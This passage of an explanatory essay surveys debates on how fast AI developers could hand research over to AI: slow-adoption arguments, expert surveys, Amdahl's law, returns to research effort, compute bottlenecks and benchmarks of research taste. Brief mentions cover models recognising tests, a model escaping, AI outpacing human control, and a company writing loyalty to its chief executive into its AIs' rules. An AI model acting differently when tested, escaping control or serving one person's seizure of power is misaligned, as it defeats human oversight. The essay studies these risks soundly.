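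Stories without dates are harder to test. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (from the reading list for 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*) is a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares's book by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. The charge of unfalsifiability has force when an author can always postpone the disaster, but some steps in such a story can be tested separately. For example, researchers can measure whether models recognise tests without waiting to see whether a model escapes.

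Writing several stories reduces the risk that readers will treat one of them as the future. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* contains five scenarios, each with two endings. They differ in whether automated research speeds up progress or progress levels off, and in whether one developer dominates or many compete. They aim to show how such assumptions lead to different problems for governments. Kastner likewise warns policymakers against designing their safeguards around his story alone. A head of state could take power, or a small group could do it together. A company could also write loyalty to its chief executive into the rules for its AIs, where employees could see it but might feel unable to object.

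## The case that the handover will be slow or incomplete

In nearly all the scenarios so far, a developer's models eventually become able to do the developer's research. Other writers dispute this or think it matters less than it seems. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to change the world over decades, whatever its developers automate. Critics such as Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus doubt that language models can replace researchers at all. Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster, who work at Meta, want developers to deliberately keep people involved in the research.

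### Change at the pace of institutions

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world slowly. A new ability has to pass through several stages before it changes much. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan used coding to illustrate these stages. A language model is a method, an AI code editor is a product that uses it, and the people who make simple apps with the editor are early adopters. Organisations and laws then have to adapt, which can take the longest.

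Each stage has its own speed limit. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss an agent that books travel, which has to make mistakes on real bookings to learn from them. Few customers want their own bookings used this way. Narayanan adds that how much harm errors do matters as well as the supply of data. He finds agents that write research reports more useful than agents that shop, partly because a flawed report does less damage than a wrong purchase.

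Narayanan and Kapoor argue in a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that even self-improving AI would face many obstacles to building and using powerful systems, because these obstacles lie outside the systems and better technical design can't remove them. American air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the drawbacks of the delay. They also think that the field is nowhere close to self-improvement, and that AI researchers may be unusually bad at finding new paradigms.

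In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to stay in charge through ordinary means such as auditing, monitoring and fail-safes. They think people can control an AI system without first aligning it, and without a scientific breakthrough. They don't describe 2035 or 2045 in detail, but they expect controlling AI to take up a growing share of most jobs. This suggests that in ten years an AI developer's research staff would still include people who set limits on the models' work, check it and answer for the results.

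The argument is weaker inside an AI company than almost anywhere else. If agents have to learn their work in a real organisation, they can do so in the developer's own. The developer can run an experiment the same day, a failed run mostly wastes computing time, and no customer or regulator has to approve the attempt. This objection does not affect Narayanan's main prediction. He told Cotra that the effect on the rest of the world would be gradual no matter what happened inside AI companies.

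Cotra worries about this combination. Companies might use AI almost entirely for AI research for a few years, so outsiders would notice little until the results reached them all at once. A hospital that takes 20 years to adopt AI would not slow such a company down. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan themselves pointed out that an attacker can misuse AI without waiting for organisations to adopt it, and they rely on defences spread across society to counter that danger. Slow adoption is therefore good evidence about jobs and economic growth, but weak evidence about how long a handover will take or how safe it will be.

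Narayanan has described what would change his mind. He would count it as evidence against the speed limit if skills a model learned in games or simulations carried over well to messy real tasks. He would also find it "super convincing" if a small team built an agent reliable enough to plan a wedding, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell. Cotra asked him to suppose he could see inside the AI companies and found that AI systems had reached the level of team leaders, made procurement decisions and moved large sums of money. He replied that this would substantially change his views. Giving AI systems that much authority is close to what a handover means, so the developers' internal records could settle much of the disagreement. In a footnote to their guide, he and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement.

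They also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Outsiders can test both predictions, and the first has held up so far. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, professional forecasters outscored bots in four successive quarterly comparisons up to mid-2025 and still led every individual bot on a more recent leaderboard. But a model could run AI experiments very well and still be no better than people at predicting elections, so the result is weak evidence about AI's ability to do research.

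In May 2026 Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $916. Kapoor, Narayanan and three co-authors pointed out that the prompt was many thousands of lines long and that Google had released neither the code nor the logs. Simple operating systems are also common student projects, so the agents might have copied one. They still accepted the result as part of the "mounting evidence" that agents can work on certain kinds of tasks for very long periods without getting stuck, but they did not concede that agents can do original work.

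### Doubts about language models

LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for years, and Marcus, a cognitive scientist, make a more basic objection. They think machines could match people, but only with a different kind of AI, so in their view the handover depends on an invention whose timing nobody can predict. The French outlet Alliancy reported in September 2026 that LeCun considers large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. The same month, according to the Spanish newspaper Expansión, Marcus disputed that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was AGI.

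A doctoral student, one of 25 AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), applied this objection to research. The student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are very valuable, while models tend to learn what is typical of their training data. Even experts with decades of experience struggle to recognise a paradigm-changing idea in advance, so a developer would have few reliably labelled examples to train a model on.

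If this is right, people at AI companies in the mid-2030s would still be looking for the next big idea, while models wrote the code and ran most of the experiments. If someone found a better kind of AI before then, that AI might take over the search too. The objection therefore suggests a delay of unknown length, but not that human researchers will always be needed.

The interviewees named evidence that would change their views. The doctoral student wanted an AI to propose a new approach to post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a useful one, and verify it on a model with about 30 billion parameters. A researcher at a large technology company would take an intelligence explosion more seriously if models became better at judging research ideas in fields whose papers they hadn't trained on. A professor in China wanted an AI to write 10,000 lines of entirely correct code, enough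 to start rewriting PyTorch, the software library that many researchers use to build models.

These tests vary widely in difficulty. By 2026, developers' models were writing most of the companies' code, so anyone who had doubted the handover because of coding had good reason to reconsider. The student's doubts were about originality, which writing more code doesn't address. Even so, the student expected AI to find significantly more efficient ways to train models within a year or two, which would be enough to speed up a developer's work without a new paradigm.

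### Research that people and AI do together

*AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025) proposes building AI in a way that keeps people involved in AI research, more than it predicts that they will remain necessary. Weston and Foerster, who work at Meta's AI research laboratory, FAIR, call their proposal co-improvement. Developers would train models specifically to do research with people, and people would become better researchers by working with the models.

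Current models already help researchers, but Weston and Foerster think this is mostly a by-product of making models more capable in general. Coding improved quickly because developers measured it and trained for it. Weston and Foerster want developers to do the same for collaboration, with tests and training data for every part of a project. A researcher and a model would together choose the problem, agree on how to measure success, design the experiment, run it and work out why it failed.

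One argument for keeping people involved is that a partnership between people and AI would be faster and safer than trying to automate everything. People and AI are currently good at different things, so together they might find the next breakthrough sooner. Past breakthroughs took a lot of trial and error, such as the combination of ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled pictures, with AlexNet, the neural network that showed what could be done with it. People who took part at every step could also steer the work, whereas an autonomous system might pursue a badly specified goal for a long time before anyone noticed.

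Under Weston and Foerster's plan for co-improvement, research staff would still take part in everything from choosing problems to writing up results in ten years. They imagine people as "always a necessary, but maximally augmented" part of science and of decisions generally. But they also expect AI to overtake people in more and more respects, and they acknowledge that co-improvement, if it succeeds, should produce a superintelligence that can improve itself. After that, people would stay in the research only because someone had decided they should.

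Competition is the main threat to such a decision. The professor in China told Field and colleagues that once AI can complete whole research cycles, "the human will become the bottleneck" and companies will try to remove people by all means. Against this pressure, Weston and Foerster's claim about speed holds only while people contribute more than they slow the work. Their case also rests on argument rather than experiment. A developer could test the claim about speed by giving a team of people and AI the same problem and computing power as an autonomous system. If the autonomous system regularly did better, the argument from speed would fail. The argument from safety might still be sound, but a company that acted on it would need its rivals to accept the same restraint.

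### How expert opinion divides

Field and colleagues found more agreement about the danger than about the timetable. Of their 25 interviewees, 20 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Many thought it would magnify every other risk, and 17 raised the worry that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, though 16 of the interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth.

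The count of 20 doesn't measure what AI researchers in general believe. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and about one in seven agreed. They found 15 of the 25 through papers and workshops on related subjects, and the other ten through professional contacts and recommendations from earlier interviewees. People who already think about self-improving AI were therefore more likely to be in the sample, although the interviewers also looked for dissenters. The definition was also broad, covering any AI that contributes meaningfully to the development of leading models. An interviewee could consider such AI an urgent risk without expecting a complete handover.

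Researchers at the leading developers mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvements, while academics more often expected obstacles that would require new ideas. Several current and former company researchers pointed to personal experience, and one recalled seeing objections from two and four years earlier proved false. Academics replied that companies have reason to exaggerate because they answer to investors. But academics have incentives too. One student said that anyone who raises the subject at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". People who believe in rapid progress also tend to leave universities for the companies, which would widen the split even if both groups saw the same evidence.

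The interviews took place in August and September 2025, before much of the recent progress in coding agents. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a repeated survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, is larger and more recent. It includes AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and policy researchers, as well as superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that in the first three rounds, the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and explained their answers in writing.

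The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that its panel's median date for AGI is 2050. The survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, defined AGI strictly. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person doing the same work.

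The date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree by 2100 that AGI exists. If it does arrive by then, the median expert gave a 25% chance of arrival by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives rough overall chances of 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, so the date by which the panel considers AGI more likely than not is later than 2050. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

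The question is about what the panel will agree on, so someone who expects AGI but doubts that the panel will recognise it should give a lower number. The Institute has had trouble with such questions before, and corrected its description of an earlier one after publishing *Introducing LEAP*.

A developer could also hand over its research to AI long before any system met this definition. An automated researcher needn't outperform the best lawyers, accountants and teachers, and in AI 2027 the superhuman AI researcher arrives before AI surpasses people at everything. Someone could expect automated AI research by 2030 and the panel's version of AGI by 2050 without contradiction, but they would have to believe, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, that abilities take a long time to spread from AI research to other work.

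### The reply from the fast side

The panel's critics have a better argument against its shorter-term forecasts. In April 2026 the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In a separate 2026 report on the future of AI research, the Institute said recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

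This is a good reason to distrust the panel's dates for software tasks. It is less clear how much earlier the date for AGI should be, because METR's tests don't measure performance in every occupation. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the panel moved in the direction its critics would expect. Both experts and superforecasters raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040, and the superforecasters raised theirs by about twice as much as the experts did.

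AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI 2027 team's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly and that its progress has strict speed limits. It also rejects their claim that people can manage the risk by controlling AI without aligning it. Narayanan and Kapoor felt that Scott Alexander, who wrote the reply, mostly talked past them. Alexander treats self-improvement as central to the disagreement, while Narayanan and Kapoor think their conclusions would hold even if AI did improve itself.

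Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) discuss the possible obstacles more directly in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Chan and Winter's 20 co-authors include Pachocki of OpenAI, Clark of Anthropic, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They expect AI to automate most, and possibly all, AI R&D within a few years. Some tentative extrapolations suggest that AI will automate months-long projects in mid-2028.

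On the supply of data, they distinguish AI research from fields such as biology, where feedback from the real world is slow and expensive. An AI research agent can change a program, observe the result on its own computers and learn from it. This is a strong reply to the speed-limit argument about the handover, though experiments still compete for limited computing power.

Like Aschenbrenner, they consider whether improvements will become too hard to find. They measure this with *r*, the returns to research effort. Once AI does all the research, progress fades if *r* is below 1 and accelerates if it is above 1. Historical data from three areas of AI research give central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else held progress back, it would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

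However, the calculation starts after full automation, which LeCun, Marcus and the sceptical interviewees doubt developers can reach with present methods. Chan, Winter and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates of *r* are very uncertain and that nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate. They argue that automation could still cause an intelligence explosion if it advanced fast enough, but the model they cite for this also includes automated hardware research, which depends on factories as well as software.

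Much of the missing evidence exists only inside the companies. Chan, Winter and colleagues want governments to consider requiring developers to report how much of their research AI does and what slows it down. Narayanan told Cotra that he strongly supports that kind of access, partly because it would give the outside world time to react if he is wrong.

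## Whether automated coding speeds up research as a whole

By 2026 models were writing most of the code at the leading AI developers, but even OpenAI didn't expect research as a whole to speed up as much as coding. The size of that difference largely determines how quickly models would take over research from staff. Staff may have years to adapt if automated coding only doubles the speed of research, but months if it causes research to keep accelerating.

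### Where Amdahl's law stops applying

By Amdahl's law, faster coding can at most double the speed of a project that spends half its time on coding, as long as the rest of the work stays the same. Making coding 100 times faster would make research five times faster only if coding originally took up 81% of the time.

In AI 2027's takeoff supplement, Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast that fivefold gain without assuming such a large share. They assume that superhuman coders speed up coding about a hundredfold, leaving waiting for experiments and interpreting the results as the bottlenecks. They still estimate a progress multiplier of 5 (the scenario uses 4), because researchers would run different experiments if coding took almost no effort.

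Suppose a project consists of five weeks of coding and five weeks of waiting for results. If automation reduces the coding time to zero, the project runs twice as fast. If the spare coders also find a way to test the same idea with half the computing, the wait falls to two and a half weeks, and the project runs four times as fast. Amdahl's law still holds, but it limits the speedup to twofold only if the waiting time stays fixed.

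The supplement's largest gain, a factor of 1.5 to 3, comes from moving chips between projects. Today a team that received all of a company's chips instead of a fifth of them might go only 1.5 times faster, because the chips would sit idle while people wrote code. With instant coding the team could go about five times faster, so it would make sense for the company to concentrate its chips on the most valuable project. Running smaller experiments where possible and wasting less compute on bugs and clearly failed runs each add a factor of 1.2 to 2. More elaborate experiments add a little, while the blind spots shared by copies of one model reduce the gain. Multiplying these guesses together gives an overall factor of 5.8, with a 90% interval of 3.4 to 10.

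This kind of multiplication probably overstates the gain. When Kokotajlo and Lifland extended their list to the superhuman AI researcher, they got a multiplier of 417, rejected it as too high and chose 25 instead. They also cite interviews with five current or former employees of leading developers, who imagined having 30 copies of every colleague, each working 30 times as fast. The employees' estimates for the separate benefits multiplied to about 14, but when asked directly how much faster overall progress would be, they said about 5 times. The benefits probably overlap, as Aschenbrenner's ways of saving compute do.

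AI 2027 turns a tenfold gain in algorithms into a fivefold gain in overall progress by adding the contributions of algorithms and computing power. Half of 10 plus half of 1 is about 5. Amdahl's law would give only 1.8, but it doesn't apply here either, because it describes tasks that delay one another. Better algorithms can improve a model without waiting for more chips, at least for a while.

### From human years to calendar months

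AI 2027 dates its milestones by shortening the time that human researchers alone would need, which Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate for a fixed staff with no extra chips. Their simulation raises the multiplier gradually as the work proceeds and divides each piece of human time by its value at that point. Their median estimates are:

| Step | Humans alone | Multiplier, start to end | With AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
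| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years (15% chance of zero) | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

The 19 years in the middle row come from a series of guesses. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that it takes 10 years of research at the 2025 pace to build an AI as good as a developer's median researcher, and five more to match the best one. Going from the median to the best therefore increases total research effort by half, from 10 years to 15. They define the next step, to a superintelligent AI researcher, as twice as large, so effort has to grow by half two more times, to 15 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 34 years. Subtracting the 15 already done leaves 19.

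Those 19 years of work would take nine months at a constant multiplier of 25 and four weeks at a constant 250. If the multiplier instead rises from 25 to 250, growing by the same proportion over each equal part of the gap, the work takes 19 × (1 − 1/10) / (25 × ln 10), or about 0.3 years. The first half takes about 12 weeks and the second half less than four.

The result depends heavily on the guesses. If the step from median to best researcher took 10 years instead of five, the next gap would be 60 human years, and AI would need about 11 months to cross it. The simulation's 80% interval for this step runs from about two weeks to 56 years. In December 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland added a note that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement, which they considered unavoidable given how little evidence there is.

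*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a critique of the forecast, adds up the gaps between milestones and finds that people alone would need well over a century to do work that AI 2027 fits into about a year. The milestones allow for some bottlenecks. A superhuman AI researcher must match the best people at every part of the job, so a task that is hard to automate would delay the milestone instead of slowing the work that follows it. But this doesn't justify the forecast's speed multipliers, which are far outside anything a research organisation has experienced.

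### When one improvement supplies the next

The method also assumes that AI keeps improving fast enough to raise the multiplier. The returns to research effort, *r*, are the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Once AI does all of a developer's research, progress accelerates only if *r* is above 1.

In the simplest model, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. With *r* = 2, if one doubling takes six months, the next takes about four and the one after that takes three. With *r* = 0.8, each doubling takes 19% longer than the last. The model assumes that extra AI researchers are useful even without extra chips for experiments.

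Kokotajlo and Lifland's guesses imply an *r* of about 4. By their account, Tom Davidson, who has built several models of AI takeoff, put it at 2 in 2022 and later at 1.2. Part of the gap comes from different measures of efficiency. Davidson mainly looks at how much less compute new algorithms need to match an old model. Kokotajlo and Lifland would also ask how much more compute the old algorithms would need to match a new model, which could be enormous if the old methods scale badly. They compare this to chess, where even billions of years of study wouldn't make Magnus Carlsen as good as the best computer programs. Davidson doubles his estimate to allow for this, but Kokotajlo and Lifland think he should raise it further.

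This is a fair objection to Davidson's method, but it doesn't establish a value of 4. Kokotajlo and Lifland get that number by assuming that 50% more research effort makes progress about five times faster, so it depends on the same guesses as the 19-year gap. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that *r* is probably near or below 1 after allowing for experiment compute and data. Even if *r* started above 1, they expect it would soon drop, leaving a total efficiency gain of less than tenfold.

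*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the feedback condition to an economy with several kinds of research. Progress in one field can make research in another more productive, and higher output can pay for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedback loops together outweigh the difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5% of research in other sectors leads to a singularity, where growth in the model becomes infinite, within six years.

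No real economy can do that, so the result is best read as very rapid growth until some limit outside the model takes effect. The simulation also assumes that software research is fully automated. Coding is only part of that research, so a developer with excellent AI coders and human research directors wouldn't meet this assumption. But Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

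In December 2025, the AI 2027 team at the AI Futures Project released the *AI Futures Model*, which gives coding a smaller role than the team's earlier work did. It divides the automation of AI research into automating coding, automating research taste, and self-improvement after people are no longer needed. In the model, further gains in coding matter less and less because the AI developer runs short of compute for experiments. The fastest takeoffs usually require a "taste-only singularity", in which better choice of experiments is enough to make each doubling of AI abilities arrive sooner than the last.

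The new model also predicts full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one. The team attributes much of this change to lower estimates of how much AI speeds up research before that point. The revisions came mostly from better modelling of the process and less from new data. Lifland gave a 30% chance of going from automated coding to superintelligence within a year, and 60% within three years. The supplement's median for nearly the same transition had been about one year. The AI 2027 team has therefore moved somewhat closer to its critics on the effect of automated coding by itself.

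### An estimate from 2026

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make the most direct attempt to test the feedback condition against current data. They distinguish the ability to automate research from what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI speeds up its own progress without any growth in staff or compute. Progress could slow down if good ideas became scarce, even with an AI that could do research as well and as cheaply as people.

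Their condition multiplies three quantities, and the product must exceed 1:

- how much algorithms improve for a given increase in research effort
- how much research effort increases when models become more capable
- how much more capable models become when algorithms improve.

Each is an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1%.

They use a value of 1 for the effect of research effort on algorithms, because both research effort and algorithmic efficiency seem to have roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and estimate that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. To keep the loop going, those 4.5 points would have to double research effort again, so each point would have to raise it by about 15%.

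To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compare Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies from early 2025 found no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster, but by 2026 Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold uplift. Compounded over 16 points, that is about 9% per point. A doubling of algorithmic efficiency would then raise research effort by about 48%, roughly half the increase needed to sustain an acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough but appears to be getting stronger.

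They think the fourfold uplift is very likely an overestimate, since it comes from employees' own impressions. It also measures how much faster people do their tasks, and labour is only one input to research. Both points suggest the true figure is below 9%. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest models may add more per point than early ones did.

The threshold is less certain than the conclusion suggests. The estimate that algorithms triple in efficiency each year dates from 2024 and covers only pretraining, the first stage of making a model. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that the whole process becomes ten times more efficient each year. Using that number in the same formula lowers the threshold to about 7%, so a true gain of 9% would be enough. But research effort may also have grown faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that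 the share of its research compute used to run internal coding models had risen a hundredfold in six months. If algorithmic progress didn't speed up to match, each unit of effort now produces less progress and the threshold is higher.

In a note for METR (2026), two of the co-authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration. The estimate is therefore useful mainly for showing which numbers matter. It is reasonable evidence that a runaway process had not already begun, but weak evidence about 2027 or 2028.

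### Whether a shortage of chips would stop the acceleration

The main remaining objection is that researchers need chips to test their ideas. If AI labour and experiment compute are complements, meaning that each is of little use without the other, a million extra researchers would mostly be waiting for compute. If the two are substitutes, researchers can make up for missing experiments by thinking harder about the ones they run.

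AI 2027 accounts for the limit that compute places on research, but with very little data. Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine a developer's whole staff thinking 30 times faster with the same chips, which leaves a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of thought. In an informal poll, six AI safety researchers said they would work about 60% as fast with a tenth of their compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for staff at leading developers, whose experiments are larger, and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth of the compute. At 22% of 30 times the speed, research would go about seven times faster. They then account for more copies of the AI and its greater skill to reach a multiplier of about 25.

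Their other reply is that better researchers get more out of the same experiments. Eight people who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind gave a median estimate that research would go 6.25 times faster if everyone at their company were as good as the best rather than the median. Developers also pay their top researchers extremely well, although they could spend the money on chips instead. Both suggest that skill matters a lot when compute is limited. But they are better evidence for the value of good judgement than for the value of easily produced code. Even so, only about half of the estimated gain came from choosing experiments well.

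Lifland adds that a developer with vast amounts of labour could move to kinds of research that need less compute. This is plausible, since people now choose projects knowing that researchers are scarce. But the projects that need less compute may be less valuable, or they may run out. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. Such agents have so far mostly found the easy improvements, like a robot picking the lowest apples, so their work could soon bring diminishing returns.

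Gains can also stall when AI improves only some of the algorithms that a model depends on. If training requires two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them by a factor of 100, the total falls by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making existing code run faster on a chip. Some of those gains have a hard limit, since code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. They call the likely result a growth spurt, an acceleration that ends when the parts AI hasn't improved become the bottleneck.

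The supply of chips for training the final model may also limit how much automation speeds up research. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that pretraining algorithms had improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale, but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Some discoveries may therefore be valuable only to a developer that keeps building larger models. If so, even perfect automated researchers would eventually have nothing useful to add once the developer's computing power stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers may instead have found algorithms that suit large models because they were building large models, and that they would look for different ones if their supply of chips were fixed.

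The world's stock of AI chips has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. This growth makes a complete halt in research progress less likely, but it is too slow to support the fastest scenarios. In AI 2027, the multiplier on research speed rises from 4 to 50 in six months, while at the current rate the stock of chips would not quite double.

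### The experiment that would decide

Past data haven't settled whether labour can replace experiment compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to answer this using changes in the relative prices of the two. A developer should spend a larger share of its budget on whichever becomes cheaper if labour and compute are good substitutes, and a smaller share if they are complements. According to Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, the findings were inconclusive.

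Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a developer could randomly assign research teams different amounts of labour and experiment compute, then compare their progress. For example, some teams could receive ten times the usual labour, some ten times the compute, and some ten times both. If extra labour achieved almost nothing alone but a great deal when combined with extra compute, the compute objection would be right. If teams with only extra labour kept pulling ahead, the case for a fast takeoff would be much stronger.

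A test of whether automated coding speeds up research would have to measure finished improvements, such as how much less compute a model needs to reach the same score, because a team can write ten times as much code without learning anything. It would also have to cover a wide range of labour, because the scenarios involve a thousandfold increase and the effect of doubling a team's labour is weak evidence of what would happen then. Hiring people for this would be very expensive, but a developer could vary the number of AI agents instead. A cheaper but weaker substitute would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

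## Whether choosing what to study stays with people longest

In several scenarios, the last thing people contribute is research taste, the ability to choose experiments well. It matters a lot if chips limit how many experiments a developer can run. Suppose two researchers each have enough computing power for 100 experiments, and 20 of the first researcher's ideas turn out to be worth keeping but only five of the second's. The second would need 400 experiments, and so four times the compute, to find as many good ideas.

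Taste is also harder to train than coding. A computer can check a piece of code in seconds, but a researcher may wait months to learn whether a direction was any good. A developer can start only a limited number of projects a year, and nobody finds out what the projects it rejected would have achieved. Success is hard to score, since researchers can learn more from a failed project than from one that raises a benchmark score by a point. In AI 2027, Agent-2's taste lags behind its other skills for much the same reasons.

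The AI Futures Model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), multiplies the rate of experiments by the taste of whoever chooses them. It assumes that someone three standard deviations above the median researcher gets 3.7 times as much from each experiment, roughly the gap between the two researchers above. The model extends this relationship exponentially, so an AI nine standard deviations above the median would get 3.7³, or about 50 times as much. No human researcher is that far above the median, so nobody knows whether ideas 50 times better exist.

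### Learning taste or doing without it

The shortage of examples may not last. Once models can code, a developer can have them run thousands of small research projects and record how each one turned out. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, point out that people usually publish only their successes, whereas automated researchers log every failed attempt. Developers could train later models on those logs. If this works, automated coding would supply the data for automating research taste, and the period in which people direct AI coders could be short.

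Developers might also manage without much taste. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) suggests that the volume of ideas might make up for the lack of it. In the example above, the weaker researcher catches up if his experiments cost a quarter as much. But volume is a good substitute for taste only when tests are accurate as well as cheap. Suppose a quick test passes every good idea and wrongly passes one bad idea in 20. The better researcher runs 100 experiments and ends up with 20 good ideas and 4 false ones. Her colleague runs 400 and gets 20 good ideas and 19 false ones, so almost half of his apparent successes will fail later.

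A third possibility is that taste depends on experience that models can't easily get. Much of what senior researchers know is about large training runs, which are few, expensive and mostly secret. People don't necessarily learn the same things from small projects. Wen, Qiu and colleagues found that some approaches mostly failed on small models but might work on more capable ones, and they expect other ideas to work on small models but fail on more capable ones. A model trained on thousands of small projects might therefore learn to choose small projects well without learning to choose large ones.

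### Predicting which idea will work

Researchers have tested one part of taste by asking models to predict the results of experiments. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two methods of getting a chatbot to break its rules. A model read descriptions of both ideas, without the results, and predicted which had won on more benchmarks. Leading models of the time did no better than chance. The team then trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool for looking up earlier papers. This system picked the winner in 77% of 1,585 newer pairs.

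The team also recruited 25 experts in language processing to judge 45 of the harder pairs, with five experts voting on each. The majority vote was correct on 22 pairs and the trained system on 29. The most accurate experts on each topic, picked with hindsight, were correct on 27, only two fewer than the system. The system was also right 63.6% of the time on unpublished ideas, some proposed by an AI, that researchers had carried out for another study.

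This is good evidence that models can learn to predict results, and that people are worse at it than they might think. But someone had already thought most of these ideas worth testing, and the benchmarks were fixed in advance, so the system didn't have to come up with an idea or decide whether the goal was worthwhile. It also learned to give correct answers without learning to explain them. When the team trained GPT-4.1 on its own written reasoning instead of the outcomes alone, its accuracy fell back to about 48%. A manager who relied on such a system would have to accept its predictions without reasons. A later study, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), trains models on a similar task, using ideas from public leaderboards.

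Models do worse when no experiment provides the answer. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced AI safety researchers score research proposals written by a Claude model, discuss their disagreements in pairs and then revise their scores. They kept only confident judgements about proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five, which left 92 pairs of proposals. They estimate that another researcher would agree about which proposal in a pair was better 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were close to chance, although both were among the best models at other tasks.

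TASTE measures agreement with experts, but when the earlier study compared experts' judgments with experimental results, their accuracy was close to chance. A model with better taste than people might therefore score badly on TASTE. But many questions in AI safety concern future systems and can't be tested by experiment yet, so expert agreement may be the best standard available.

Anthropic has tested a more everyday kind of judgement. It showed models the work leading up to 129 moments when a researcher had gone somewhat off course, and asked for the next step. Claude Opus 4.5 beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. *The Capitalist's Conscience*, a commentary on the results, notes that Anthropic chose moments where the person could have done better, and that another Claude model was the judge. The improvement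 between the two models is more informative than either score. Anthropic still reports large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to choose.

### Agents on problems with a score

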